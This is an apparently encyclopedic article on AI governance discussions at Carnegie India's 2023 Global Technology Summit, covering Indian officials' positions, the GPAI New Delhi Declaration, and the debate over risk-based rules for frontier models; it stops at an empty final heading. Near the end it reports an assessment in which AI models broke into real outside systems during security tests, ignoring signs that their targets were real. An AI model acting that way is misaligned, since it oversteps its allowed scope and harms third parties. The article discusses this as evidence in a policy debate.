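# AI governance and safety sessions at Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit 2023

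## The December 2023 summit and its sessions on AI

The Global Technology Summit (GTS) is a yearly conference on technology policy in India. Carnegie India and India's Ministry of External Affairs have run it together since the first edition in 2016, according to Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026). Carnegie India is the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American foreign-policy think tank. The eighth edition took place in New Delhi from 4 to 6 December 2023, under the theme "Geopolitics of Technology". The ministry expected about a hundred speakers and more than forty public sessions, according to the press release on which ThePrint's *Eighth edition of Global Technology Summit to begin in New Delhi* (2023) is based.

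India's foreign ministry co-hosts the summit through its Policy Planning and Research Division and calls it India's "flagship event on geo-technology". AI policy in India belongs to a different ministry, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). This suggests that the summit is more about diplomacy than rule-making, and the published agenda, Carnegie India's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023), supports that reading. It lists no item at which governments negotiate or adopt anything. It does list addresses by three of the foreign ministry's ministers, a conversation with the US principal deputy national security adviser, a speech by the American official responsible for export controls, and a panel on iCET, the technology initiative that India and the United States launched in January 2023. The year before, the Embassy of India, Budapest (2022), had advertised the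 summit in Hungary, including closed-door "Track 2" talks, or unofficial dialogue between countries.

The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, has kept using the summit this way. At the tenth edition, in December 2026, he argued that AI would reshape the global order and that India needed stronger capabilities and trusted partners (Hindustan Times, *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships*, 2026). So a minister's remark at the summit is best read as a position put to foreign governments and companies, and it does not commit India to anything.

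### Six weeks of AI diplomacy

The 2023 edition fell in the middle of an unusually busy stretch:

- **30 October:** US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, which included safety testing and reporting requirements.
- **1–2 November:** The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **4–6 December:** The Global Technology Summit met in New Delhi.
- **8–9 December:** Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a provisional deal on the AI Act, a law that sets heavier duties for riskier systems.
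- **12–14 December:** India hosted the summit of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), whose members adopted the New Delhi Declaration on the 13th.

Speakers who discussed regulation in New Delhi on 6 December could refer to the American executive order and the Bletchley Declaration, but they spoke two or three days before anyone knew what the EU's AI law would contain.

The Bletchley Declaration, which India had endorsed, is the closest thing to a shared reference on AI safety from those weeks. It concerns "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. These include foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participating countries recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic,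 harm" from such models through deliberate misuse or loss of control. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

The governments that signed the declaration made modest commitments. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop their own "risk-based policies", which the declaration expressly allows to differ according to national circumstances. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety, continue a global dialogue, and meet again in 2024. The declaration places a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing and evaluations, on developers and encourages them to be open about their plans. It has no enforcement, no thresholds and no deadline beyond the next meeting, and it does not require governments to pass any laws.

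Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed, though secondary sources disagree about the number. The UK government's list has 29 entries, one of which is the EU, so counting every entry as a country gives the wrong figure. Carnegie India's newsletter, *India Tech Tracker* (2024), makes this mistake when it says "twenty-nine nation-states" adopted the text. The UK government's press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) is inconsistent. Its summary counts the EU among the 28 countries, but its body lists 28 countries "as well as the EU". New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, so the current count is 29 countries plus the EU.

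India did not join a narrower agreement made on the second day of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and ten companies. Five of those companies (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft) had speakers on the New Delhi agenda a month later, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Mistral AI and xAI did not. No Chinese officials or companies were on the agenda, although China had endorsed the Bletchley declaration.

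GPAI, which met in New Delhi the week after the summit, is an intergovernmental partnership that supports research and applied projects on AI. Fourteen countries and the EU founded it in 2020, and fourteen more countries had joined by December 2023, according to ThePrint's *Global framework required to leverage the opportunities of AI* (2023). GPAI and the Bletchley group had different members, although each included 28 countries and the EU. Mexico, New Zealand and Slovenia were founding members of GPAI but are not on the original Bletchley list, and China was at Bletchley but has never belonged to GPAI.

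In December 2023, India was GPAI's host and incoming chair, while Japan was lead chair. The confusion over India's role dates from November 2022, when members elected India and newspapers announced that it would "assume the chair". An article in Swarajya had such a headline, but its text named Japan as lead chair for 2022–2023 and India as incoming chair. Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists India as incoming chair in 2023, lead chair in 2024 and outgoing chair in 2025. An announcement by the prime minister's office, in PMIndia (2023), called the 2023 role "current incoming Support Chair". Narendra Modi confirmed the order when he opened the meeting on 12 December. In the text of the speech published by PMIndia, he greeted Japan's minister as the outgoing chair and said India would preside the following year.

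### The sessions on AI governance

Carnegie India sorted the three days roughly by subject. The first introduced AI and digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared digital systems for identity, payments and data on which governments and companies build services. The second went mostly to DPI, and the third mostly to AI. These are the sessions that dealt with how to govern AI:

| Date | Session | Question or premise on the agenda | Speakers |
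| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 December | Panel: "What Is the Future of Artificial Intelligence?" | Could countries converge on AI, and can governments, companies and civil society steer generative AI responsibly without blunting it? | Officials from India, the US, Germany and the UK; Google, Salesforce and Microsoft |
| 6 December | "Ministerial Conversation" | None | Rajeev Chandrasekhar, minister of state at MeitY |
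| 6 December | Panel: "Intelligent Regulation of AI: The Way Ahead" | What do governments' differing approaches to generative AI mean for those who build and use it? | Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft; an Indian technology lawyer, the head of an Australian university centre and a Carnegie Europe fellow |
| 6 December | Conversation: "Responsible AI: Building Bridges for the Future" | Companies and civil society already agree that AI needs some guardrails | A Meta vice president for privacy policy |
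| 6 December | Keynote: "Driving Global AI Regulatory Framework" | None | Nivruti Rai, head of Invest India, the government's investment promotion agency |
| 6 December | Keynote and panel: "Military Applications of AI" | What risks does military use of generative AI carry, and how far can states regulate it? | The UN's disarmament chief; Indian and US arms control diplomats; a member of India's Union Public Service Commission; professors from Oxford and Tel Aviv |
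| 6 December | Panel: "The Evolving AI Landscape: Risks and Responsibilities" | People either play down the risks or overblow them, so what is a clear view? | Meta, Google and SAP; IIT Madras, the OECD and the Digital Public Goods Alliance |

The opening panel discussed whether governments, companies and civil society could work together, but all seven panellists came from governments or companies. Only the moderator, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, came from elsewhere. (He returned to the summit in December 2026 as a speaker from Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026).) Half of the regulation panel's six listed speakers worked for AI companies and none worked for a government, so nobody on it had to defend an actual rule. Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, was listed just before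 that panel on the programme, but she spoke by video message.

Going by the affiliations on the agenda, India was the only country from the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, taken as a political group) with speakers on the four AI governance panels. African and Latin American speakers took part in other sessions. Sierra Leone's technology minister discussed digital public infrastructure, the Kenyan and Brazilian data protection authorities discussed privacy law, and a computer scientist from the University of Pretoria joined a panel on AI skills.

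Some sessions outside the table came close to the subject. On 5 December Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, who chairs the drug maker Biocon, held a conversation on AI and biotechnology. The Bletchley Declaration had singled out that pairing as dangerous, but the agenda framed the discussion around whether regulation would slow or speed up innovation. The export control panel on 6 December used American restrictions on AI chip sales to China as its main example. Those restrictions were arguably the strictest form of AI governance in practice in 2023, though Carnegie India listed the panel under trade and geopolitics.

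Much of the rest of the programme was about digital public infrastructure (DPI). Eight session titles contain the abbreviation, seven of them on 5 December, when four of the day's seven panels were about how to design, pay for or export such systems. A book discussion that day was also about DPI. India had just spent its year as G20 president promoting DPI to other countries, and it had achieved more in DPI than in frontier models. About fifteen titles mention AI, more than mention DPI, but many of those sessions were about payments, computing power, skills or lessons from an online retailer.

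No session title names AI safety or frontier risk. The word "frontier" appears once, in "AI and the New Frontiers of Biotechnology", and "safety" does not appear in the titles or descriptions. The organisers preferred "responsible" and "generative", although 28 countries had put "frontier" and "safety" at the centre of a declaration a month earlier. Speakers on the regulation panel still discussed the subject, and disagreed about whether ordinary risk-based rules could work for frontier models. In October 2024, Carnegie India held a smaller "Innovation Dialogue" in Bengaluru, where "approaches to AI safety" was one of the topics for the invitation-only discussions, as ThePrint reported. The four themes of the 2026 summit, by contrast, were AI at scale, technology partnerships, security and geopolitics, and digital governance and society, according to IANS's *India to host 10th edition of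 Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026).

### What record survives

Carnegie India produced a report on the 2023 summit, which can be downloaded from its series page, *Global Technology Summit*, along with reports on all the other editions from 2016 to 2025. The 2023 report is probably a digest rather than a transcript, since Carnegie India's later *GTS Report 2025* (2025) has chapters of "discussion highlights" and closed-door discussions, followed by the agenda. Footage should also exist, because the news channel WION was the summit's official broadcast partner, according to India Education Diary's *Geopolitics of Technology takes centre stage* (2023). However, the partnership does not establish which sessions WION broadcast or whether anyone kept the recordings.

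Press coverage of the AI sessions is sparse and uneven. The regulation panel received the fullest coverage, with MediaNama (2023), an Indian news site on technology policy, quoting the moderator and five of the six listed speakers. It also quoted Markham Erickson of Google, who is not on the published agenda. Either he was a late addition or his remarks come from another session, and the article does not identify the session for any of its quotations. ThePrint's report on the 4 December panel covers only one of the seven panellists, the MeitY official Abhishek Singh. It gives India's view of global convergence but does not report whether the American, British or German official agreed. MediaNama also includes a point from the ministerial conversation, but only as relayed by the regulation panel's moderator.

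Foreign press coverage of Jaishankar's inaugural address includes Prensa Latina's *India stresses the need to democratize technology* (2023). The US official's conversation on national security and technology appears in SPAN (2024), a US embassy magazine. In *We are at a crossroads with technological developments* (2023), the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) reported that its head had spoken at the military session. This is evidence of her keynote but not of the other panellists' participation.

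Carnegie India had also commissioned essays on the summit's theme beforehand. One of them, *AI for All, Beyond the Global North* (Sharma and Ramann, 2023), argued that India needed a comprehensive strategy if it wanted to lead in AI governance, because it had less AI infrastructure than the jurisdictions already setting norms. The essay helps show what the organisers were thinking in November, but it is not evidence of what anyone argued at the summit.

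Three of the sessions in the table are known only from the agenda, leaving aside Carnegie India's own report and any surviving footage: the conversation on responsible AI, Rai's keynote on a global regulatory framework, and the panel on risks and responsibilities. The panel is the worst loss because it was the only one with "risks" in its title and it started from the complaint that people exaggerate in both directions. The agenda records that complaint and names the six people due to respond, but not what they said.

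## What Indian ministers and officials said about AI

S. Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, said little about AI when he opened the summit on 4 December. He discussed regulation of technology in general, saying that many technologies "come with their downsides" and that governments had responded to earlier ones with "regimes, treaties and rules", according to a news agency report in ThePrint. He welcomed the debate about responsible use of AI and left the government's case to Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state at MeitY, whom he called "absolutely the right person" for it.

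Jaishankar had more to say about who gets to make and use technology. He credited DPI with "democratising technology" and pointed to the huge volume of transactions on UPI, India's instant payment system. Asked about globalisation, he said it should mean "dispersed production", with no single centre producing for everyone else. Prensa Latina also reported that he wanted more democratic use of technology, to avoid the consequences of monopoly. Neither account links these remarks to AI, but a MeitY official did so the same day.

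Carnegie India's agenda lists solo sessions for three other Indian ministers and for S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant. None of their session titles mentions AI, and the press reports on the AI debate quote none of them.

### Abhishek Singh's case for a global framework

Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at MeitY, made the government's most developed argument, partly on the opening day's AI panel and partly to a ThePrint reporter on the sidelines.

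On the panel, he warned that governments might go on debating innovation against regulation without settling on a common framework. AI might then "get limited to a few companies or a few countries", and everyone else would lose its benefits. He thought agreement was within reach because the G7's Hiroshima process, the G20 declaration, the American guidelines and the Bletchley Declaration already had "certain common elements" that only needed to be brought together. He also said global collaboration was key to getting big technology companies to follow whatever governments agreed, presumably because one government alone has limited leverage over them.

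On the sidelines of the summit, Singh said he wanted consensus on principles that included access to computing power and secure datasets, as well as unbiased algorithms and ways of assessing AI systems. He wanted access written into the safety agreement itself, and hoped GPAI's members would do that in New Delhi the following week. This partly answers the objection that shared safety principles do nothing for a country without chips.

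The claim about common elements is weak on access to computing power and datasets. The texts Singh listed may well overlap on safety and trustworthiness. But in the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories "welcome" policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, and they don't mention computing power or datasets. Merging the existing texts would therefore have produced a statement on trustworthy AI with very little about the problem that worried Singh most.

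He also told ThePrint that India approaches AI regulation at home from the "point of user harm". Under this approach, a regulator considers whether an AI system harms its users and how to make it safe, trustworthy and accountable so that it doesn't.

This test has much to recommend it. A regulator can apply it to a chatbot or a lending app, whatever the size of the model, without forecasting what future models might do. It suits a country where far more people use large models than build them. It also has a history in Indian internet policy. *India calls on GPAI member states to work together* reports that Chandrasekhar told a GPAI summit that "we all should be concerned about user harm" and asked for common rules on safety and trust for both the internet and AI.

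Taken literally, though, the test leaves out many of the people AI can hurt. A person shown in a deepfake or an applicant turned down by a bank's system is usually not the user of the software involved. In the deliberate misuse that worried governments at Bletchley, the user causes the harm. Singh may have meant something broader, since he said that the government measures user harm through "safety, security and building trustworthy AI". But the article gives no definition of harm and no threshold for government intervention.

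### Chandrasekhar's hybrid model

Chandrasekhar spoke on 6 December with Evan Feigenbaum, a vice president of the Carnegie Endowment. The fullest account is a government press release that the Nagaland Tribune, a regional newspaper, carried as *India does not believe in adopting a 'one-size-fits-all model'* (2023). "Neither the European model nor the American model works for us," he said. He described the American model as letting the market regulate and the European one as putting citizens' rights first. India wanted a hybrid that would balance the two.

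It isn't clear what the market half of this hybrid means. Patel (2023), in *Hybrid EU-US model of AI regulation is the best approach for India*, took it to mean letting industry regulate itself. MediaNama reported that on the regulation panel, the moderator Amlan Mohanty paraphrased the minister as combining market measures with "rights-based regulation". Yet in the same conversation Chandrasekhar said that India was moving away from "the abstract concept of self-regulation" and towards "legally holding platforms accountable" for safety and trust. He went further at a business conference in Bengaluru, saying that the time for self-regulation had long passed, according to Storyboard18's *Rajeev Chandrasekhar, MoS IT, cautions against creating a narrative that demonises AI*.

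On the most coherent reading, companies decide what to build and sell, and platforms are legally responsible when their products hurt someone. That would fit the user-harm test, because both the liability and the test apply mainly once a product is in use. It does not specify what the developer of a large model would have to do before release. The problems Chandrasekhar named were misinformation, deepfakes and the "general toxicity of the Internet", which India was already treating as social media issues.

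India's IT minister called safety and trust the country's "fundamental principles" and said it was satisfying that they had dominated the talks at Bletchley. But he also said that India did not want to "demonize" AI by looking at it only in those terms. CIOTechOutlook's *India Should Embrace AI's Potential Says IT Minister* (2023) also reports his worry that governments, "when they react, tend to overreact", and his preference for guardrails that are easy to understand and enforce.

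Much of what ministers and officials said was about economic growth. Chandrasekhar expected the digital economy to grow from 11% of India's GDP to 20% by 2026, with AI as a "kinetic enabler". He acknowledged a "constraint in our capacity", above all in training large models. The government was working on a plan to build up computing capacity in the public and private sectors.

Nivruti Rai, the head of Invest India, was more upbeat that day. CIOTechOutlook reported her saying that India had all the raw materials for AI, which she listed as data, software and programmers, without mentioning computing power. She also argued that defects, bias, manipulation and malware called for a legal framework, and she recommended technical protections such as federated learning, which trains a model without gathering the data in one place. It is unclear from the article whether she said this in her keynote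 on global regulation or on the iCET panel.

Chandrasekhar also set a timetable, calling it "crucial" that governments align towards "a common protocol or framework for AI" within six months, a period that would include the GPAI summit and the next AI safety summit, in South Korea in May 2024. Although he warned against demonising AI, he argued for urgency on safety grounds. In Bengaluru on 16 December, he said that over the next six to nine months AI would evolve in ways "we may not anticipate or fully understand", according to a government release in India Bureaucracy's *Minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar Engages in a Fireside Chat* (2023). Governments at Bletchley had given similar reasons, calling the capabilities of frontier models poorly understood and hard to predict.

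### The New Delhi Declaration

GPAI's ministers adopted the New Delhi Declaration on 13 December. In the official text, GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they noted the "rapid pace of improvement in advanced AI systems", but the risks they listed were misinformation, unemployment, lack of transparency and fairness, damage to intellectual property and personal data, and threats to human rights and democratic values. They did not mention frontier models, catastrophic harm or loss of control. The Bletchley signatories had covered many of the same everyday risks but then focused on frontier AI, whereas GPAI's ministers focused on access and on agriculture, which they made a new priority for the partnership.

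Singh got part of what he wanted. The ministers acknowledged a need for "equitable access to resources" and supported India's intention, as the next lead chair, to promote projects that would widen access to computing, datasets, algorithms and software. This was much more specific than anything on access in the Bletchley text, but no government promised any chips, data or money. On bringing the existing texts together, the ministers acknowledged the G7, Bletchley and G20 statements in a single sentence and left regulation to each member's "respective jurisdictions".

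At a briefing that day, Chandrasekhar described the result in grander terms than the ministers had used. He said members had agreed that GPAI would play a central role in shaping AI governance and would make AI's benefits available to the people of the Global South, according to Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). The ministers had written of "a key role" and of "low and middle-income countries". Chandrasekhar also suggested that if a "vast majority" of countries could agree on minimum terms, it would be easier to deal with those that disagreed, according to Firstpost's *GPAI 2023 all member nations adopt New Delhi resolution* (2023).

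The common protocol did not arrive on his timetable. When GPAI's ministers met again in New Delhi in July 2024, their main decision was to form an integrated partnership with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with equal standing for all members (GPAI, 2024). In December, they had promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". Their new declaration said international cooperation was important in bridging digital divides, but it did not mention computing power or datasets, even though India was chair. In November 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) published an analysis concluding that "nobody seems to have a clear collective vision" for regulating AI. The EU had comprehensive legislation, China had rules for particular technologies, and the United States relied on voluntary commitments.

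The evidence so far suggests that agreement on principles does very little by itself to spread access to computing power and data. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but this did nothing to lift American restrictions on selling AI chips to China. Lele and Pradhan (2026) blame the weak implementation of earlier international AI principles partly on a lack of enforcement and partly on the limited inclusion of the Global South. The limited inclusion supports Singh's case for a wider agreement, but the lack of enforcement suggests that such an agreement would also need some way to make members keep their commitments.

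Where access to AI computing improved in India, it was because of public money and did not require a global framework. Krishnan said at the 2026 AI Impact Summit that the government had chosen to subsidise computing for researchers, start-ups, smaller businesses and students, and that it now cost nearly a third of the global price, according to Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*.

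Singh's fear of concentration has held up better than his remedy. He went on to run the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, and warned in a speech in Mumbai that Indians' use of AI was growing faster than the country's capacity to build its own systems. IANS's *India must catch up and leapfrog in AI* reported his remarks alongside concerns that foreign platforms were training on Indian data at a massive scale.

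### India's own rules after the summit

On 1 March 2024, less than three months after Chandrasekhar warned that governments overreact, his own ministry seemed to do so. MeitY told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to label such systems as fallible and warn users through a consent pop-up, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024). The order followed an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to a journalist, shortly before a national election.

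MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) presented the order as an advisory about duties that online platforms already had under the IT Act and its 2021 rules. It was not a new AI law, but it required permission before release, which is a much stronger control than anything Indian officials had proposed at the summit. The ministry imposed this requirement in response to a chatbot's political answer, without any finding that the model was dangerously capable.

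Critics said that the permission requirement would stifle start-ups and that MeitY had left key terms undefined. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory and dropped the requirement, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. In the new version, it told platforms to ensure that people did not use AI models to create or spread unlawful content. This differs considerably from the user-harm test as Singh had explained it, because it treats users as possible offenders as well as possible victims.

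Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, saw the episode as proof of the government's agility. Dropping a bad rule within two weeks is better than keeping it. But a company deciding that month whether to launch a model in India would have seen the government introduce and withdraw a licensing requirement without any legislation, which is hard to reconcile with Chandrasekhar's wish for rules that are easy to understand.

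MeitY took longer over its next attempt, announcing national guidelines on 5 November 2025 after a report on AI governance that January. SCC Online's *MeitY launches India's AI Governance Guidance with 'Do No Harm' principle* (2025) treated avoiding harm as central to them, while AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines With Deliberate Focus On Enabling Innovation* (2025) stressed "innovation over restraint". The government leans towards the law firm's reading. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) describes a framework of principles that "prioritises innovation over restraint".

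MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) reflects both concerns that officials raised in December 2023. It discusses infrastructure and capacity building before regulation, risk and accountability. In his foreword, Krishnan mentions algorithmic bias and protecting "vulnerable groups" from harm, which covers people the user-harm test would miss because they never used the system. The guidelines also recommend an AI Governance Group, a committee of technology and policy experts, and an AI Safety Institute. By contrast, no session title at the summit included the word "safety".

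The guidelines are recommendations, though, and the legal accountability that Chandrasekhar described would have to come from other laws. His successor as minister of state, Jitin Prasada, was similarly cautious about international rules. He said in December 2025 that the coming AI Impact Summit would produce recommendations "rather than framing immediate binding regulations" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). In January 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, advocated a "techno-legal" model of regulation. *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says* (Patel, 2026) reported his argument that law alone could not govern the digital age and that India would pair legislation with technical tools developed in India whose results would stand up in court.

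## The dispute over regulating the most capable models

Chandrasekhar's hybrid model did not specify what developers should have to do before releasing a large model. The panel "Intelligent Regulation of AI: The Way Ahead", later on 6 December, discussed this in more depth than any other session with a surviving press report. Its speakers disagreed about whether countries need matching rules, whether anyone can regulate frontier models according to risk, and how much existing law already covers.

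MediaNama's article does not say which session its quotations came from. The agenda lists Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Marcus Bartley Johns of Microsoft and Melinda Claybaugh of Meta only on the regulation panel, so they probably made their remarks there. Johanna Weaver of the Australian National University also sat on a panel about geopolitical fragmentation the day before, but her remarks on frontier models fit the regulation panel better. The article does not quote the sixth panellist, Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe.

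### Do differing national rules do harm?

Sellitto was head of global affairs at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He worried that regulations might differ so much between countries that companies could not offer their models to users and businesses in some countries. He expected serious consequences for trade, geopolitics and security.

Johns, who handled government affairs in Asia for Microsoft, was more concerned with growth. He said fragmentation would "slow down that pace of diffusion" and make it harder to spread good ideas from countries like India. Smaller firms would struggle to plan or raise capital if they could not promise investors some regulatory certainty "one to two years down the line". He also thought countries needed partnerships to combat foreign influence operations online, which AI could make worse.

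The argument about investors is an argument for stable rules, and matching other countries' rules is only one way to get stability. A start-up can plan around an unusual national law that doesn't change, but it could not have planned around MeitY's short-lived permission requirement of March 2024. Johns's argument about diffusion was stronger. A firm expanding into ten countries has to satisfy ten regulators, however stable their rules are, and Microsoft can afford that far more easily than an Indian start-up can.

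Claybaugh, Meta's director of privacy and data policy, said a one-size-fits-all approach would not work, much as Chandrasekhar had said that day. She wanted governments to look for gaps in their existing rules on privacy, copyright and bias, and adapt those rules to AI.

The two positions could be reconciled if governments agreed on what counts as a frontier model and how to test one, but kept their own laws on everything else. The panel's moderator, Amlan Mohanty, proposed something similar three months later in *Why We Need a Global AI Compact* (2024). He expected countries to differ on privacy and copyright, but wanted a standard definition of foundation models, shared safety benchmarks for deploying them, and a neutral international body to keep both up to date. Participants in an earlier meeting had taken a similar view, according to Carnegie India's *Closed-door Discussion on ‘Artificial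 Intelligence’* (2023). They thought differing rules on content moderation were tolerable, since a single set was never likely, but expected countries and companies to want harmonisation on catastrophic risks.

This doesn't fully answer Sellitto, because Mohanty would leave copyright and privacy laws to each government, and a strict one can keep a model out of a country just as a safety rule can.

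All three companies had a commercial interest in what they argued for. They offer AI products in many countries, so common rules would lower their costs, and Claybaugh's preference for adapting existing law would probably mean fewer new duties for Meta. These interests don't make the companies' arguments wrong, but they may help explain why none of the company speakers, as quoted, mentioned what a country might gain from setting its own rules, such as the chance to try one that others have rejected.

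Markham Cho Erickson of Google argued that governments should start by agreeing on high-level principles, because AI crosses borders and safety rules made in one jurisdiction affect people in another. It is not clear where he said this. He is not on the Carnegie India agenda, which has Eunice Huang speaking for Google on two other AI panels. The agenda may well be incomplete, since it also omits Aiysha Hussain, whose talk at the summit is listed in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Emerging Technologies and Regulatory Update* (2023). Erickson's remark is therefore evidence of what Google argued at the summit, but not of an exchange with Sellitto or Claybaugh.

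### What foreign officials said about convergence

At the 4 December panel on convergence, Abhishek Singh called for a global framework. Seth Center of the US State Department, Emran Mian of the British technology department and Stefan Schnorr of the German digital ministry were also on the panel, but no known press report quotes them.

Two months later, Center said that AI safety and risk "truly needs to be a global conversation", according to Nextgov's *US has shared AI security interests with ‘every country around the world’* (2024). A conversation is much less than the framework Singh wanted, but the remark does not show how Center answered him in New Delhi. Center also thought that the United States could compete in technology while protecting human rights. American and Indian participants discussed AI in private during the summit, on the sidelines of a review of iCET, according to an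 essay by Mohanty and Ashima Singh for the Carnegie Endowment.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, thought governments were already converging. His evidence, reported in The Hill's *Google global affairs chief says global alignment on AI ‘going surprisingly well’*, included Europe's progress towards new AI rules and the American executive order. The order lasted less than fifteen months, until President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

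American states then wrote their own rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", so a company could face three different deadlines for the same event.

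This fragmentation is milder than the kind Sellitto described. Different reporting deadlines add staff work and legal fees for a company, but they don't stop it from offering a model anywhere. Different definitions may cause more trouble. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, warns that legal definitions of frontier models may drift further apart, and wants Congress to have a federal body write a single definition based on capabilities. This is close to Mohanty's proposal, but it would cover only one country.

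By December 2026, speakers at the summit were discussing the same tension in terms of "digital sovereignty". Business Standard reported that they thought sovereignty should mean more control and resilience without cutting countries off from global technology.

### Can risk-based rules work for frontier models?

Under risk-based regulation, rules get stricter as the estimated likelihood and severity of harm rise. Sellitto said Anthropic already treated its own models this way. It released models with low risks, but tested those that might have higher risks and made them safer before release. He thought companies should start by regulating themselves like this, and governments should eventually make the practice a legal requirement for more powerful systems.

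Weaver, the founding director of the university's Tech Policy Design Centre, considered the risk-based approach "fundamentally flawed" for advanced frontier models. She said that risk is a calculation of probability and that these models operate in ways that are "impossible to predict".

Her argument has force. Sorting models into low, medium and high risk is guesswork if nobody can estimate how likely a harm is. An insurer can estimate the likelihood of a house fire from records of many houses and fires, but a regulator has no such record for a new frontier model, which may be able to do things that earlier models could not.

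Still, rules can work without a precise probability. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie compares powerful AI to a plane whose engineers think it has a one-in-five chance of crashing. He argues that governments would regulate the design of such a plane, and that even a 1% chance would be far too high. A regulator can therefore act without knowing whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Much risk-based law also doesn't require a calculation in each case. The EU's AI Act, for example, lists high-risk uses, including many in hiring and credit scoring, and attaches duties to them.

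Regulators can also avoid the calculation by measuring what a model can do. For example, they might test whether it can find and exploit software flaws without help, and require extra security if it can. They would not have to estimate how likely a criminal is to use it. The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission can change the thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. The Act also uses a cruder measure, which presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

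Capability triggers answer much of Weaver's objection, but they have two weaknesses. Someone still has to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to trigger regulation, which means judging likelihood and severity, even if a regulator does so once for a whole class of models. Tests also show only what a model did during the test. Participants in the June 2023 discussion made this point about audits, saying there was no guarantee that a model would "never behave in a way that we don't expect".

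A later case is relevant to both sides of the dispute. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

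A capability trigger could have identified these models as skilled at hacking and required precautions, but it could not have shown that they would disregard signs that their targets were real. Weaver was right about that kind of unpredictability, but it is a reason to take more precautions around testing, not to give up on rules. The incidents are also awkward for Sellitto's approach, because he described testing as the step that makes a risky model safe enough to release, and here the testing itself exposed outsiders to harm.

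In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A regulator could then look at how a company runs its tests and secures its systems, without first deciding which models are dangerous. New York partly takes this approach by applying its duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

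### From company policy to law

The weak point in Sellitto's plan was the period of self-regulation. Less than three weeks before the panel, OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described the turmoil as evidence of the shortcomings of self-regulation. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark later came to a similar view. In a remark that Ritchie quotes, he said that if it matters so much when a company changes its own rules, that is "a giant flashing sign that it should be a regulated thing".

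The states have now taken roughly the step that Sellitto wanted, although he probably had national governments in mind. California now requires developers to publish safety frameworks, which was previously voluntary, and New York and Illinois will do the same in 2027. The laws make it easier to see what a developer has promised, but companies still write the frameworks themselves and have a great deal of freedom over what to include.

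Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Participants in Carnegie India's June 2023 discussion had suggested something similar. They thought regulators knew so much less than the companies that a government might license a more technical body to act as an intermediary.

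Some critics think no such scheme can work. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron and argues that certification or licensing would mainly help technology companies keep their products secret. The secrecy objection is weaker against laws that make companies publish their frameworks. The piece also argues that safety problems typically emerge when people use a model, and this is a good reason not to treat an audit as proof of safety.

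The AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This order is odd because the EU began with the models that Weaver thought unsuitable for risk-based rules and put off the more ordinary systems for which such rules seem easiest to write.

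### Existing law and the division of duties

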